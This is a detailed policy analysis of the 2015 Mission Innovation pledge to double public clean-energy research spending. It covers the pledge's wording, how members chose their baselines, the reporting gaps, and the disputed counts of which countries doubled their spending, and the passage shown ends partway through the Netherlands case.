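# Mission Innovation: the 2015 pledge to double public clean-energy research, and what it teaches about funding AI safety research

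## What governments promised in Paris in 2015

Mission Innovation is a group of governments that promised in 2015 to try to double their yearly public spending on clean-energy research within five years. This covers research and development on low-carbon energy, though each government decided for itself whether to count nuclear power, carbon capture and cleaner coal. Twenty countries launched the group on 30 November 2015, at the opening of the United Nations climate conference in Paris. They held about 80 percent of the world's clean-energy research budgets, according to an estimate in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015).

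Most of the governments did not double their spending on clean-energy research. In *Mission Innovation, Phase 2* (2023), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted one country that had, while Mission Innovation itself counts six. The case is also useful to anyone who wants governments to make a similar promise about AI safety research (work meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable and harmless).

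### Why governments pay for energy research

A company that invents a better battery keeps only part of the benefit. Competitors study the patent, hire away the engineers and copy what they can. Customers get a cheaper product, and people who never bought the battery breathe slightly cleaner air. Because the company weighs its costs only against its own returns, it will do less research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Economists usually recommend that governments pay for some of the rest.

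Energy is a hard case of this. In much of the world emitting carbon dioxide costs little or nothing, so a low-carbon technology has to beat coal on price, with little or no financial reward for the damage it avoids. Change is also slow. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mission Innovation Tackles Clean Energy Challenges* (2016) cites Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, as saying that a substantial shift in energy generation has historically taken more than 50 years. Few private investors will wait that long. Even so, by Pew's figures, energy had received only about 1 percent of the US government's research budget since the mid-1990s, compared with 20 to 25 percent for health and almost half for defence.

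The money pays for research, development and demonstration. Research produces new knowledge, such as the discovery of a material that turns sunlight into current more efficiently. Development turns that knowledge into a working device. Demonstration means building a first full-scale example, such as the first power station fitted with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide, to learn whether it works and what it costs outside a laboratory. Governments do not always count all three together. One demonstration plant can cost as much as a great many laboratory projects, so a country's total may depend heavily on whether it includes demonstration.

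Promising technologies often fail to get from the laboratory to the market because the risk is too high and the payoff too distant for ordinary investors. The White House used the common name for this gap, the "valley of death". In successful cases, a private buyer takes over work that public money started. In an interview in Paris, the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, spoke with delight of one example, a flying wind turbine. Its original designer, Makani Power, had won a grant from his department before Google acquired the company.

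### How the pledge came about

American scientists and executives had been asking for a large increase in federal energy research for years. In *How Moniz pushed energy innovation onto Paris' main stage*, the reporter Kirkland (2015) traced the idea to November 2010, when President Obama's council of science advisers urged the government to raise spending to $16 billion a year. Moniz, then a physicist at MIT, sat on that council. Earlier that year, a group of business leaders including Gates had proposed the same figure. Five years later, federal spending was still a little over $5 billion, but Moniz was running the energy department.

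India, more than anything else, turned an American budget request into an international pledge. *A peek into how governments and industries meet*, Davenport and Wingfield's December 2015 account in the New York Times, begins the story with Obama's visit to New Delhi that January. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, told him that India needed new electricity to lift people out of poverty, that coal was the cheapest source, and that India would use clean energy if breakthroughs made it inexpensive. Obama's staff began to think about a coalition of governments that would pay for such breakthroughs. In June Gates urged the French president, François Hollande, to put energy research on the agenda in Paris. In August, by Kirkland's account, Gates wrote to Moniz and then telephoned him to propose pairing a group of private investors with government promises to double research budgets.

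India had still not submitted its national climate plan in late September, when Moniz flew to San Francisco for a half-hour meeting with Modi. Obama, Hollande and Gates pressed the case within the next day and a half, around the UN General Assembly in New York. Modi agreed and suggested the name Mission Innovation. The two accounts differ on who played the leading part. A source close to Gates told Kirkland that it would not have happened without Moniz. In both accounts, though, the governments wanted Modi's support for a climate deal at least as much as the research. Moniz said the French hosts considered India's participation essential for going ahead.

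Obama, Hollande, Modi and Gates announced the pledge together on 30 November. Gates's Breakthrough Energy Coalition, the private half of the effort, consisted of 28 investors from ten countries, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Jack Ma of Alibaba and the Indian industrialist Ratan Tata. They agreed to put at least $2 billion into young clean-energy companies, half of it from Gates, Davenport and Wingfield reported. The coalition was legally separate from Mission Innovation, but Gates set the condition that its members would not invest in a country whose government had stayed out of the pledge. *Doubling Research and Development for Clean Energy* (Leggett, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, described the condition more softly, as a priority for participating countries. Under either version, a government that signed but left its budget unchanged would have qualified just as well as one that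 doubled it.

### Why money was easier to promise than emissions

A country that accepts an emissions target has to burn less coal, oil or gas than it otherwise would, which leaves some of its own people worse off. In Modi's India, about 300 million people had no electricity. The emissions pledges that countries brought to Paris were too weak, as the negotiators admitted, and could have left the world more than 3 degrees warmer. A government can meet a research target by giving money to its own universities, laboratories and companies, without putting coal miners out of work.

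This probably explains some of the names on the list. Biofuels Digest's *20-nation Mission Innovation coalition launches to spur clean energy R&D, investment* noted that the members included some of the largest oil and gas producers, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. None of them had to promise to pump less. The sums were also small. Davenport and Wingfield cited a World Bank figure of up to $100 billion a year for the global energy transition, several times what all the members together were being asked to add. Doubling also avoided the hardest dispute in climate diplomacy, over who owes what to whom, because each country would measure itself against its own past spending. According to Kirkland, the Obama administration hoped the package would "sweeten the pot" before the negotiations over what rich countries should pay to help poorer ones.

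The people who launched the pledge defended it partly as a way to get stricter emissions targets. David Turk, an official in Moniz's department, told Kirkland that cheap technology at scale leads political leaders to become more ambitious over time. On this view, a country that refuses a strict target today may accept one in ten years, once clean power costs less than coal. Obama (2015), in *Remarks Announcing the Mission Innovation Initiative in Le Bourget, France*, added that cheaper versions of existing technologies would not be enough, so somebody would have to invent new ones. He granted that there is no "direct correlation" between the money spent and the speed of invention, but argued that more people with more resources are more likely to find an answer sooner.

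Critics answered that research was the wrong thing to emphasise. Joe Romm, a former energy department official, accepted that countries underinvest in research but thought the results would take too long to arrive. Richard Kauffman, who ran energy policy for New York State, argued that solar power had become cheap through "the tremendous benefits of scale", and that other countries had created that scale by installing panels. Obama had cited the same fall in solar prices as proof that public investment works. His example seems to have combined research funding with a good deal of money for building things, so it is weak evidence for research alone, and Kauffman has the stronger argument on solar prices. Obama's other point still holds, though, because building cannot lower the price of a technology that nobody has invented yet.

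### Who signed, who joined later and who left

Seven of the 20 founders were European: Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Five were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile), six from Asia and the Pacific (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Australia) and two from the Gulf (Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). The European Union, represented by the European Commission, joined as the 21st member on 1 June 2016. Finland and the Netherlands followed that November (Mission Innovation, *Ministers Welcome New Members, Announce Technology Innovation Challenges*, 2016). IISD (2018), a reporting service on environmental negotiations, reported that Austria had joined as the 24th member in May 2018. Mission Innovation welcomed Morocco as the 25th a year later.

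That was the group's peak membership. When it began a second phase in May 2021, its announcement (Mission Innovation, 2021) still referred to 25 members to date but listed only 23. Indonesia and Mexico, both founders, were missing, and the announcement did not explain why. Mission Innovation's *Observers* now lists Mexico as an observer. According to Research Professional News' *European Commission also reaffirms EU’s commitment to Mission Innovation 2.0*, Spain joined during the second phase. That brought the group to 24 members: the European Commission and 23 countries, still including the United States. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, named the same 24 when it agreed to host the group's secretariat.

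Published counts of Mission Innovation's members differ, sometimes on the same website. Mission Innovation's *Our members* lists 22 countries and the Commission, while the IEA's *Mission Innovation* gives 24 and the Commission, one more than the IEA's own list of names. Mission Innovation's *Ministers* also has entries for 22 countries, but Germany is missing. ITIF wrote that 23 countries and the EU made the pledge in 2015, but 20 countries made it that year, and the EU was not among them. The error matters a little when calculating a success rate, because the late joiners had less time and, in some cases, different starting years.

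### What the governments actually wrote

Mission Innovation's founding text is the six-paragraph *Joint Launch Statement* (2015). It is not a treaty. Leggett told Congress that the initiative was "related to, but not part of" the UN agreement then under negotiation, so any legal force the Paris Agreement might acquire would not extend to Mission Innovation.

The funding pledge is one sentence long, and nearly every phrase in it is open to interpretation. Under it, each member "will seek to double" its "governmental and/or state-directed" investment in clean-energy research and development over five years.

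The pledge committed governments only to seek to double their spending on clean-energy research. In the United States, as in many of the other democracies that joined, the executive proposes a budget and the legislature decides whether to appropriate the money, so President Obama could not commit the funds himself in Paris. His administration proposed a budget for the pledge in February 2016, described in the American Presidency Project's *Fact Sheet* (2016). Even if Congress had refused all of the money, the United States could truthfully have said that it had sought to double its spending.

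Officials dropped the word "seek" almost at once. The White House wrote in a fact sheet that the 20 countries "are committing to double" their budgets, and UNFCCC's *Mission Innovation* (2015), a notice from the UN's climate secretariat, described them as already committed. But later in the same fact sheet, the White House used the more careful wording "will seek to double" for American funding. Obama also said "seek" on stage.

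The phrase "governmental and/or state-directed" widens what a country may count under the pledge. It seems to include research by state-owned companies, which a ministry can direct but which may never appear in a government budget. That could be a lot of money in countries with large national oil or power companies. The "and/or" lets each government count either kind of research or both.

The pledge to double spending "over five years" required growth of about 15 percent a year, compounded, which is very fast for a public budget. It was unclear when the five years began. Kirkland wrote that the goal was to double by 2020, and Pew wrote "by the end of 2020". Mission Innovation's own release of November 2016 has 2021 in one paragraph and "2020/21" in another. The pledge also didn't specify how quickly spending should rise within the five years. A group of countries spending $15 billion a year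 could meet it by climbing in equal annual steps to $30 billion, which would add $45 billion over the five years compared with the old level. They could also meet it by holding spending flat for four years and doubling it in the fifth, which would add only $15 billion.

The statement says the new money "would be focused on" transformational technologies, meaning ones that could spread across countries with very different economies and energy markets, and that governments would design projects to attract private investors. This restates Obama's argument about inventing new things. The statement gives no test for whether a technology is transformational, and it then says that every country's portfolio "is unique and reflects national priorities". A government could therefore spend the increase on modest improvements to existing equipment without breaking its pledge.

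The statement uses the firmer verb "commit" for cooperation and reporting, but "seek" for the money. Participating countries "commit to work closely with the private sector", and in the last paragraph each one "commits to provide, on an annual basis, transparent, easily-accessible information" on its research efforts. The statement lists the purposes of this reporting as promoting transparency, engaging interested parties, finding chances to collaborate and helping private investors decide where to put their money. It does not list checking whether countries had doubled their funding. The White House promised more on the members' behalf when it wrote that they would report regularly on progress towards their goals.

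### What they left out

The founders did not define clean energy. The American list in the White House fact sheet includes nuclear power and carbon capture, but other members were free to include or exclude either. The founders also did not settle whether demonstration counts. Their text mentions only research and development, but the White House described a US portfolio that extended to demonstration. The IEA describes the whole pledge as covering research, development and demonstration.

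They also set no common starting year. Each government chose its own baseline, the yearly spending figure from which the increase is counted. Morocco's, according to Mission Innovation's page for that country, is the average for 2012 to 2017, which extends two years into the pledge period. The statement does not mention inflation either. If prices rise 2 percent a year, a budget that doubles over five years buys only about 80 percent more.

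Each government reported its own figures, and nobody was appointed to audit them. A member that missed the target or stopped reporting faced no penalty.

Finally, each country pledged to double its own budget rather than contribute a share of a common total. Those spending least therefore promised the smallest increases, and doubling was harder for a country that had already raised its budget before 2015 than for one that had neglected it. In June 2015, a group of British scientists and economists had proposed a "Global Apollo Programme", in which each developed country would spend 0.02 percent of its national income on clean-energy research for ten years. That formula would have required the largest increases from the countries furthest behind. It would also have singled out governments that were spending too little, which may be why doubling was easier to agree on.

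### From 10 billion dollars to 15

At the launch, the UNFCCC put the members' combined spending at about $10 billion a year, which would double to $20 billion. The energy ministers released their baselines and doubling plans when they met in San Francisco on 2 June 2016. These put combined spending higher, at "nearly $15 billion" a year, rising to just under $30 billion by 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Moniz Hosts Gathering of World’s Energy Ministers in San Francisco* (2016). People usually quote these later figures for Mission Innovation.

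Mission Innovation (2016) announced the national plans, noting that each member "independently determines" its own strategy, and the plans varied. Indonesia's energy minister promised to multiply his country's research budget by nine. Pew put the United States' federal baseline at $6.4 billion in fiscal year 2016, more than two-fifths of the whole group's total, with a planned rise to above $12 billion by the end of 2020. (Pew also called this growth of 200 percent, which would be a tripling.) The combined target of $30 billion therefore depended heavily on appropriations by the US Congress. The combined target also changed how the promise was presented. In Paris each country had its own goal, but by November 2016 Mission Innovation was writing that members would double their "collective investments", a target the group could reach even if several members did not increase their spending,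 provided the large ones increased theirs enough.

The European Union's joining accounts for some of the missing $5 billion. The American figure had also grown, from the "more than $5 billion" the White House gave in November 2015 to the $6.4 billion Pew reported the following April. The rest may come from a rough first estimate, or from what governments decided to include once they had to write down a number.

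## How governments set their baselines and reported their spending

To set a baseline, officials in each country added up what their government had spent on the programmes it called clean energy, either in one past year or on average over several. They sent the figure to Mission Innovation's secretariat, which ran the group's daily business. Members first did this before their ministers met in June 2016. They sent new figures that November and before each yearly meeting from 2017 to 2019, according to Mission Innovation (2019), a compilation of that year's country reports. The secretariat converted the figures into dollars and added them up, and the ministers announced the total.

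Canada, for example, chose the financial year 2014–15 as its baseline and counted C$387 million of research, development and demonstration, which the secretariat converted to $298 million. For the third year of the pledge, Canada reported C$539 million, or $416 million. The difference, about $118 million, was part of the $4.6 billion increase that ministers announced in Vancouver in May 2019.

The survey form had 31 lines, from energy efficiency in industry to fuel cells, in categories borrowed from the IEA, but each government chose which lines to fill in. Mission Innovation warned that a zero might mean only that a country had supplied no information. The table therefore does not show whether a country with a zero for nuclear power did no nuclear research or did a great deal and left it out.

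### Choosing a starting year

China used 2015, the year of the pledge, as its baseline. The United States and Japan used their 2016 financial years, and Italy used 2013. Mexico used the average of 2013 to 2015, and Austria used the average of 2014 to 2016.

Some of these choices made doubling easier. Italy planned to go from €222 million in 2013 to €444 million in 2021, which gave it eight years to meet a five-year pledge. That takes growth of about 9 percent a year, against 15 percent for doubling in five years. Japan's choice made doubling harder, because any increase in the first months after Paris would also have raised its baseline. Averages are probably the fairest method for a small country like Chile, whose baseline was only about $4 million, because one large grant can distort a single year.

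Many members' energy research spending was also at a low point in the years before Paris. In *Mission Impossible?*, a University of Strathclyde policy brief, Hannon (2016) found that public energy research budgets had fallen by $5.5 billion, or almost a third, between 2009 and 2013. Several governments had funded extra energy research through stimulus programmes during the financial crisis, and that money had run out. A country that measured from 2013 could therefore report a large increase even if it had only partly returned to its earlier level of spending.

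### What each government called clean

Which programmes a government counted mattered more than which baseline year it chose. The table compares five members, using the figures and notes they sent to the secretariat.

| Member | Baseline | Nuclear power | Fossil fuels | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$107 million | Counted | Carbon capture only | Left out demonstration |
| Canada | C$387 million | Counted | Oil, gas, coal and carbon capture | Counted demonstration |
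| China | 25 billion yuan | Counted | Coal, including carbon capture | Listed the deployment of electric vehicles |
| France | €440 million | Left out | Carbon capture only | Added fundamental research after the baseline |
| Germany | €450 million | Left out | Carbon capture only | Counted project grants, not the core funding of institutes |

*From fossil to low carbon*, a 2021 review of public energy research around the world by Zhang, Gallagher and colleagues, noted that Australia and Canada counted nuclear power, that Canada also counted some oil, gas and coal research, and that China counted cleaner coal. According to the country reports, nuclear research was under a tenth of Australia's baseline and about a quarter of Canada's, and oil and gas made up another sixth of Canada's. Canada's spending on oil and gas research then grew quickly, and by the third year it accounted for a third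 of the country's reported increase. Some of this work may well cut emissions, since extracting and refining oil uses a lot of energy. But few people who heard the pledge in Paris would have expected it to pay for oil and gas research.

Coal was the largest single item in China's baseline, at 9.1 billion yuan out of 25 billion. China's submission, published in Mission Innovation's *Plans and Priorities*, openly listed the "clean utilization of coal" first among the things it counted, ahead of renewable energy. It also listed the deployment of electric vehicles, which isn't research. There is a serious argument for including coal. China still got 64 percent of its electricity from coal in 2019, by Zhang and colleagues' figures, so making its coal power stations more efficient would avoid a great deal of carbon dioxide emissions, though it might also keep them running longer. Mission Innovation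 never settled whether coal should count. Hannon complained as early as 2016 that the group had made "cleaner fossil energy" a priority without clearly defining it.

France, by contrast, told the secretariat that it spent roughly €500 million a year on nuclear research and that its commitment excluded this money. The excluded programme was larger than the entire French baseline of €440 million. The exclusion seems reasonable if the government did not want to double its nuclear research, but it also means that France promised to double less than half of its spending on low-carbon energy research.

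France also changed its definition, counting fundamental research from the first year after the baseline. By the third year it was reporting €471 million, an apparent rise of 7 percent. About €59 million of that was listed as basic energy research, and without it the total is €412 million, which is below the baseline. The €59 million may not match exactly what France added, so the true change is uncertain, but the reported growth may have come entirely from the wider definition.

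Germany counted grants for particular projects but left out nuclear safety research and the core funding of its research institutes. Austria used an even narrower definition, counting only the "flagship" projects in two national programmes, which had received an average of €16 million a year. In its first year as a member it reported €30 million, nearly double its baseline.

Japan and the United States set their baselines very differently. Japan declared 45 billion yen, about $408 million, for a list of innovative technologies that it hoped would produce results by 2050. This was less than either Germany or France declared, although Japan had one of the biggest energy research programmes in the world. In Hannon's figures for 2013, Japan and the United States together accounted for about 63 percent of the spending of the 12 members he could compare. Much of the gap between Japan's baseline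 and its total spending is probably nuclear research, which does not appear on its list. The United States counted almost everything. Its baseline of $6.4 billion covered 12 federal agencies and ran from "use-inspired basic research to demonstration", in the words of the Department of Energy's *Mission Innovation at DOE*. Doubling therefore required the United States to find another $6.4 billion a year and Japan about $0.4 billion.

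Members outside the rich world also differed in what they counted. Brazil's regulators require private energy companies to spend money on research, and Brazil counted the clean-energy projects approved under these rules, along with finance from its national development bank. The pledge's phrase "state-directed" seems to cover the companies' spending, although it is private money. For projects that served the power sector in general, Brazil counted only a portion of the spending, equal to the share of renewables in its electricity. India was much stricter. It counted the direct costs of projects but not the salaries of permanent government scientists, so Brazil would have reported more than India for an identical programme.

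### Why a small baseline makes doubling easier

Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on energy research and declares $40 million of it as its baseline. If it then adds $40 million a year in new money to the declared programmes, it has doubled its baseline and kept its promise, but its total spending has risen by 40 percent.

If only half of the 40 is new and the government moves the other half from research it never declared, the declared figure still doubles, but total spending rises by only 20 percent. If the government moves the whole 40, it can spend nothing extra and still announce that it has doubled clean-energy research.

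| | Declared | Undeclared | Total | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | 40 | 60 | 100 | |
| All 40 is new money | 80 | 60 | 140 | 40 percent |
| Half is new, half moved | 80 | 40 | 120 | 20 percent |
| All 40 moved | 80 | 20 | 100 | None |

If a government declares a share *s* of its energy research, and a fraction *m* of the increase comes from undeclared programmes, doubling the baseline raises its total energy research spending by a fraction *s* × (1 − *m*). Nobody could calculate *m* from the survey, because governments did not have to report what happened to the undeclared programmes.

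There is some evidence on *s*. The secretariat looked at eight members that reported to both Mission Innovation and the IEA. In a footnote to its review of the first five years, Mission Innovation (2021) wrote that the declared spending made up as much as 70 percent of public energy research budgets, and that several members had left low-carbon technologies such as nuclear power and carbon capture out of their baselines. At 70 percent, doubling the baseline would raise total spending by at most 70 percent. The same review describes the pledge as covering the "priority areas that members have committed to doubling", which is a smaller promise than the one the founders made in Paris.

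Two American groups accused governments of choosing small baselines on purpose. ITIF's *Pay Attention to the Other Paris Climate Agreement*, a commentary from late 2019, said that many countries "lowballed their spending baselines" so that they could easily claim to have doubled them. ClearPath, a clean-energy policy group, wrote in 2018 that some baselines were significantly lower than actual spending, which allowed "a certain amount of gaming". The country reports support the claim that baselines were small, but they are much weaker evidence of motive, because a government with an honest reason for a narrow baseline would have reported the same figures as one that wanted an easy target. France may have left out nuclear power because it wanted to expand other things, and Germany may have counted project grants because ministers can change those from one year to the next.

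### How good the yearly figures were

The country reports for 2019 contain many warnings about the spending figures. Italy described its second-year figure as provisional and its third-year figure as an estimate, and said that both covered only about 80 percent of actual spending. The European Commission had only partial data for 2018 because it was still signing contracts. The Netherlands put an "important disclaimer" above its numbers, which were not yet official. Some of these gaps would have made spending look too low. Italy's reported total, for instance, was below its baseline, but a complete count might have put it at or above it.

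Other figures are hard to check because the baseline has no breakdown. The United Kingdom listed its entire £200 million baseline as unallocated spending. The next year it reported £349 million, spread over more than 20 lines. The increase of nearly three-quarters might reflect a large new programme, or the first-year count might have included spending that the baseline left out, but the two figures cannot be compared line by line. The European Commission, France, Germany and Finland also gave their baselines as a single sum. Japan provided a breakdown, but its categories overlap and add up to 88 billion yen, nearly twice the 45 billion it declared.

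India's report gives inconsistent figures. It lists three research programmes on energy storage, energy conservation and hydrogen whose stated costs total nearly $250 million a year, but it puts the country's total for all clean-energy research in the third year at $109 million. Somebody may have written dollars instead of rupees. A published mistake this large suggests that nobody compared the text of the country reports with the tables.

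China's third-year figures matter much more, because China accounted for over half of the total increase. China reported 35 billion yuan in the second year and 42 billion in the third, a rise of exactly 20 percent. Every category also rose by 20 percent, allowing for rounding. Coal went from 14 billion to 16.8 billion, renewables from 8.1 billion to 9.72 billion, nuclear power from 4 billion to 4.8 billion, and hydrogen from 0.7 billion to 0.84 billion. Real budgets don't grow this uniformly. The year before, China's spending on coal research had grown by 39 percent and its spending on nuclear research by 14 percent. The most likely explanation is that somebody multiplied the second-year table by 1.2, either as a projection or because only the total was known. Neither China nor the secretariat labelled the figures as an estimate.

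The extra 7 billion yuan is about $1.06 billion. Mission Innovation's claimed increase over the baseline grew by $1.5 billion between the second year and the third, so roughly 70 percent of that growth may come from this one multiplication. China may have spent the money, but the table isn't good evidence that it did.

### The claimed increases and the missing American baseline

Mission Innovation's *Impact Report* put members' combined spending above their baselines by 12.7 percent ($1.1 billion) in the first year, 38.8 percent ($3.1 billion) in the second and 55 percent ($4.6 billion) in the third. On this basis Mission Innovation declared that its members were "on track" to double their spending. Taking these totals as given, the arithmetic is right, because spending that doubles over five years at a steady rate of growth will be about 52 percent up after three.

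A 55 percent increase of $4.6 billion implies a baseline of about $8.4 billion, but the members' combined baseline in 2016 was $14.8 billion, by ClearPath's figure. The $6.4 billion difference is the same size as the American baseline.

Two checks confirm that the United States had dropped out of the count. First, Mission Innovation wrote that China had the largest increase "of reporting members", so the total must include China, whose baseline was $3.8 billion. Adding the United States would bring the baselines of those two countries alone to $10.2 billion, which is already too high for the total. Second, in the country reports, the baselines of 18 members other than the United States, including China, add up to about $8.3 billion (converting the British and South Korean figures at 2018 exchange rates). Their most recent increases add up to about $4.5 billion. That accounts for nearly all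 of the money in the announcement, leaving almost none that could have come from the United States.

In 2018, ClearPath said the Trump administration was still assessing its position in Mission Innovation. The United States remained a member and supplied a chapter for the 2019 country reports, with news of prizes and of grants for solar power, nuclear power and carbon capture. But Zhang and colleagues describe reporting to the secretariat as "sporadic" and name the United States as an example. The United States failed to keep its commitment to report regularly, which was firmer than its pledge to double spending.

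It is sensible to leave a country that has sent no figures out of a growth calculation, provided that its baseline is removed too. Mission Innovation did this correctly but explained too little of it. The *Impact Report* refers to "reporting members" without naming the absent country or mentioning that this country had held more than two-fifths of the original baseline. A reader who remembered the 2016 target of $30 billion a year would have assumed that the group was over halfway from $15 billion to $30 billion.

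With the American baseline restored, the $4.6 billion increase would be a rise of 31 percent on $14.8 billion if US spending had not changed. But ITIF put American clean-energy spending at $6.8 billion in 2019, nearly 15 percent more than when the pledge began, which would add roughly $0.9 billion. That brings the group's increase to about 37 percent, still well short of the 52 percent needed to be on track. ClearPath seems to have done a similar calculation a year earlier, when Mission Innovation reported growth of 38.8 percent. ClearPath's figure was about 22 percent, close to the 21 percent obtained by dividing $3.1 billion by $14.8 billion.

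The group of countries used to calculate the percentages also seems to have changed slightly from year to year. The claimed increases imply a baseline of about $8.7 billion in the first year, $8.0 billion in the second and $8.4 billion in the third. Rounding explains part of the variation, but not the difference between the second year and the third. Each numbered year also covered different calendar years for different countries. Austria's first year was 2018, which was the third year for Italy and the Netherlands. Australia and Mexico had supplied only two years of figures, and Indonesia only one.

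The combined total also doesn't show what the money was for. China accounted for $2.6 billion of the $4.6 billion increase, or about 56 percent, and almost half of China's increase was reported under coal. About a quarter of the growth announced in Vancouver was Chinese research on coal, including carbon capture. The *Impact Report* mentions in a box about China that cleaner fossil fuels and carbon capture took about 40 percent of the country's spending in 2018. But its list of what members had spent since 2015 gives totals for renewables, hydrogen, transport, buildings, carbon capture and electricity grids, and has no entry for coal. China alone had reported about $6.2 billion for coal over the three years, which would have made it the second-largest item on the list, after renewables at $8.7 billion.

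### Checking against the IEA database

ITIF checked these claims against the IEA database, a yearly record of government energy research budgets, and found in its 2019 commentary that spending had risen by only 12 percent in the three years after the pledge. ITIF's longer study, *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019), put the members' increase since 2015 at $2.6 billion, compared with the $4.6 billion that ministers had announced a few months earlier.

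Governments supply the figures for the IEA database as well, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so ITIF was a little too generous in calling them "honest reporting". The database's advantage is that it leaves governments with fewer choices. The IEA asks for all public energy research, including fossil fuels and nuclear power, so a country can't improve its result by moving money from undeclared programmes to declared ones. The figures also go back to 1974, so anyone can try different starting years and see whether the result depends on them. And the IEA had set no target for its members, so they had less reason to adjust the numbers in their favour.

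The two counts sometimes disagree about whether a country's spending rose or fell. The Netherlands reported to Mission Innovation that its spending had gone from €100 million to €205 million in three years, and the *Impact Report* highlighted it as one of two members that had already doubled their spending. ITIF listed the Netherlands among the countries where clean-energy research had fallen since 2015. Both could be accurate, because the Dutch government had put extra money into pilots and demonstration projects under a new climate agreement, and other energy research could have shrunk in the meantime. Germany's figures could also differ, because it reported three new programmes to Mission Innovation that it left out of its return to the IEA.

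The main weakness of the IEA database is its coverage. It tracks the agency's 30 member countries, which include the United States but not China, India or Brazil. When Hannon tried to use it in October 2016, he found figures for only 12 of Mission Innovation's 21 members, and the latest year he could compare was 2013. Mission Innovation's third-year total included China but not the United States, so neither source by itself could show whether the group as a whole was on course.

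Zhang and colleagues tried to build a complete record by taking the IEA's figures for its members and filling the gaps with statistical yearbooks, ministry budgets and Mission Innovation's country reports. Even after a lot of cleaning, the data were still inconsistent. The IEA's figures are for planned spending, while China's are for actual spending. The IEA's figures also include demonstration, which the Chinese and Indian figures leave out. The data also included about $2.6 billion of spending worldwide, much of it in China, that governments had not assigned to any technology.

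Zhang and colleagues' estimates for China and India differ widely from what those countries reported to Mission Innovation. They estimate that China spent $2.8 billion on non-fossil energy research in 2018, whereas China reported $3.8 billion, excluding coal. The real gap is probably wider, because they adjusted for purchasing power parity, which normally makes Chinese spending look bigger. One possible explanation is that they counted state-owned companies separately, while the pledge let governments include state-directed research. For India, they found $2.6 billion, nearly all of it for nuclear power, far more than the $109 million that India reported.

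Zhang and colleagues estimate that state-owned companies in Brazil, Russia, India, Mexico, China and South Africa spent $17 billion on energy research in 2015, more than the entire Mission Innovation baseline. Most of it went to fossil fuels and nuclear power. These figures are often unaudited, and the researchers caution that companies may exaggerate them when a government is pressing for more research. A country that wanted to reach its target through the "state-directed" part of the pledge could have had a lot of this spending to count.

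Which country spends the most depends on whose figures are used and whether nuclear power counts as clean. ITIF wrote in 2019 that the United States spent more on clean-energy research than China and Japan combined. But China and Japan reported figures to Mission Innovation that total about $7.0 billion, slightly more than ITIF's $6.8 billion for the United States. Zhang and colleagues rank China ahead of the United States if nuclear power is excluded and behind it if nuclear is included.

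### What the reporting made public

Despite these faults, people outside government knew more about energy research spending after five years of Mission Innovation than before. Several members had never shared such figures in an international forum until they joined, according to the secretariat's 2021 review. In Brazil, where regulators, public banks and several funds all pay for energy research, officials had no single record of the total. They started building one with the IEA's help and credited Mission Innovation for prompting it. India agreed on a common template with the IEA, and China worked with the agency on better methods.

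The head of the secretariat, Jennie Dodson, acknowledged in 2021 that "we still have much more to do" on transparency. By then the secretariat was reporting figures for 18 members, whose combined spending had risen from a baseline of $8.1 billion to $13 billion after four years. The review gave the number of countries next to the total, which the *Impact Report* had not done. It also put China's increase at about $2 billion, down from the $2.6 billion reported the year before, and did not explain the change.

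Most members did not cite a budget law or a set of accounts for the spending they reported, so outsiders had no document to check a ministry's claims against. ITIF (2023) later objected that Mission Innovation "neither provides nor cites any sources" for its data, which is too harsh a description of the 2019 country reports. They include tables in national currencies and notes on what many governments had left out, and the European Commission named the project database it had used.

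The published detail was still good enough for other people to use. The French note on nuclear power and the Chinese line for coal made it much easier for critics to show how far the definitions differed. Zhang and colleagues used the 2020 edition of the country reports for countries that the IEA database does not cover.

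## How much spending rose, and who doubled it

For most members, the five-year pledge period ended in 2020 or 2021. Mission Innovation then announced that its members were spending $5.8 billion a year more on clean-energy research than when they started, for a total of $18 billion extra over the period. It said that "a number of countries" had doubled their spending and named six. In its 2023 count, ITIF found that only the United Kingdom had doubled its spending.

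| | Mission Innovation's final count | ITIF's final count, 2015 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Doubled | $583m to $907m, up 56% |
| Chile | Doubled | $13m to $6m, down 52% |
| Japan | Doubled | $2,874m to $3,311m, up 15% |
| Netherlands | Doubled | $265m to $409m, up 54% |
| Norway | Doubled | $300m to $297m, down 1% |
| United Kingdom | Doubled | $652m to $1,390m, up 113% |
| Whole group | Up $5.8bn a year | $21.1bn to $26.8bn, up $5.7bn a year |

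ITIF's amounts are in 2022 dollars at purchasing power parity, a conversion based on what money buys in each country.

The two totals in the last row cover different countries and nearly match by coincidence. ITIF had no figures for China, India, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, and the largest increase in its table is the United States' $2.4 billion. Mission Innovation's third-year and fourth-year counts included China and left out the United States, and its final count probably did too.

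### Six countries or one

The two sides disagree mostly because they measured different things. Mission Innovation compared each member's spending with its declared baseline, while ITIF tried to compare each country's total spending on clean-energy research in 2020 with its total in 2015.

This explains Japan almost completely. Japan declared a baseline of 45 billion yen and promised to reach 90 billion. ITIF's 2019 study found that Japan spent 280 billion yen on clean-energy research in 2015, so the declared programmes were about 16 percent of the total. Adding 45 billion yen to them and changing nothing else would raise the total by 16 percent, and ITIF's final count shows a 15 percent rise. The match is partly luck, because ITIF adjusted for inflation and Japan's baseline was for a slightly later year. But both counts of Japan are probably right, because Japan kept its promise, which amounted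 to raising its clean-energy research by about a sixth.

The Netherlands declared a starting figure of €100 million and reported spending €205 million for 2018, according to Mission Innovation's *Country Highlights* (2019). A year later, in Mission Innovation's *Highlights in 2019*, the Dutch government wrote that public funding for energy innovation had risen from €153 million a year in 2015 to €320 million. Spending doubles in both versions, but the second starting figure is about 50% higher, and the Dutch government did not explain the change. ITIF's starting figure is higher still, so the Netherlands, like Japan, had probably declared only part of its spending.

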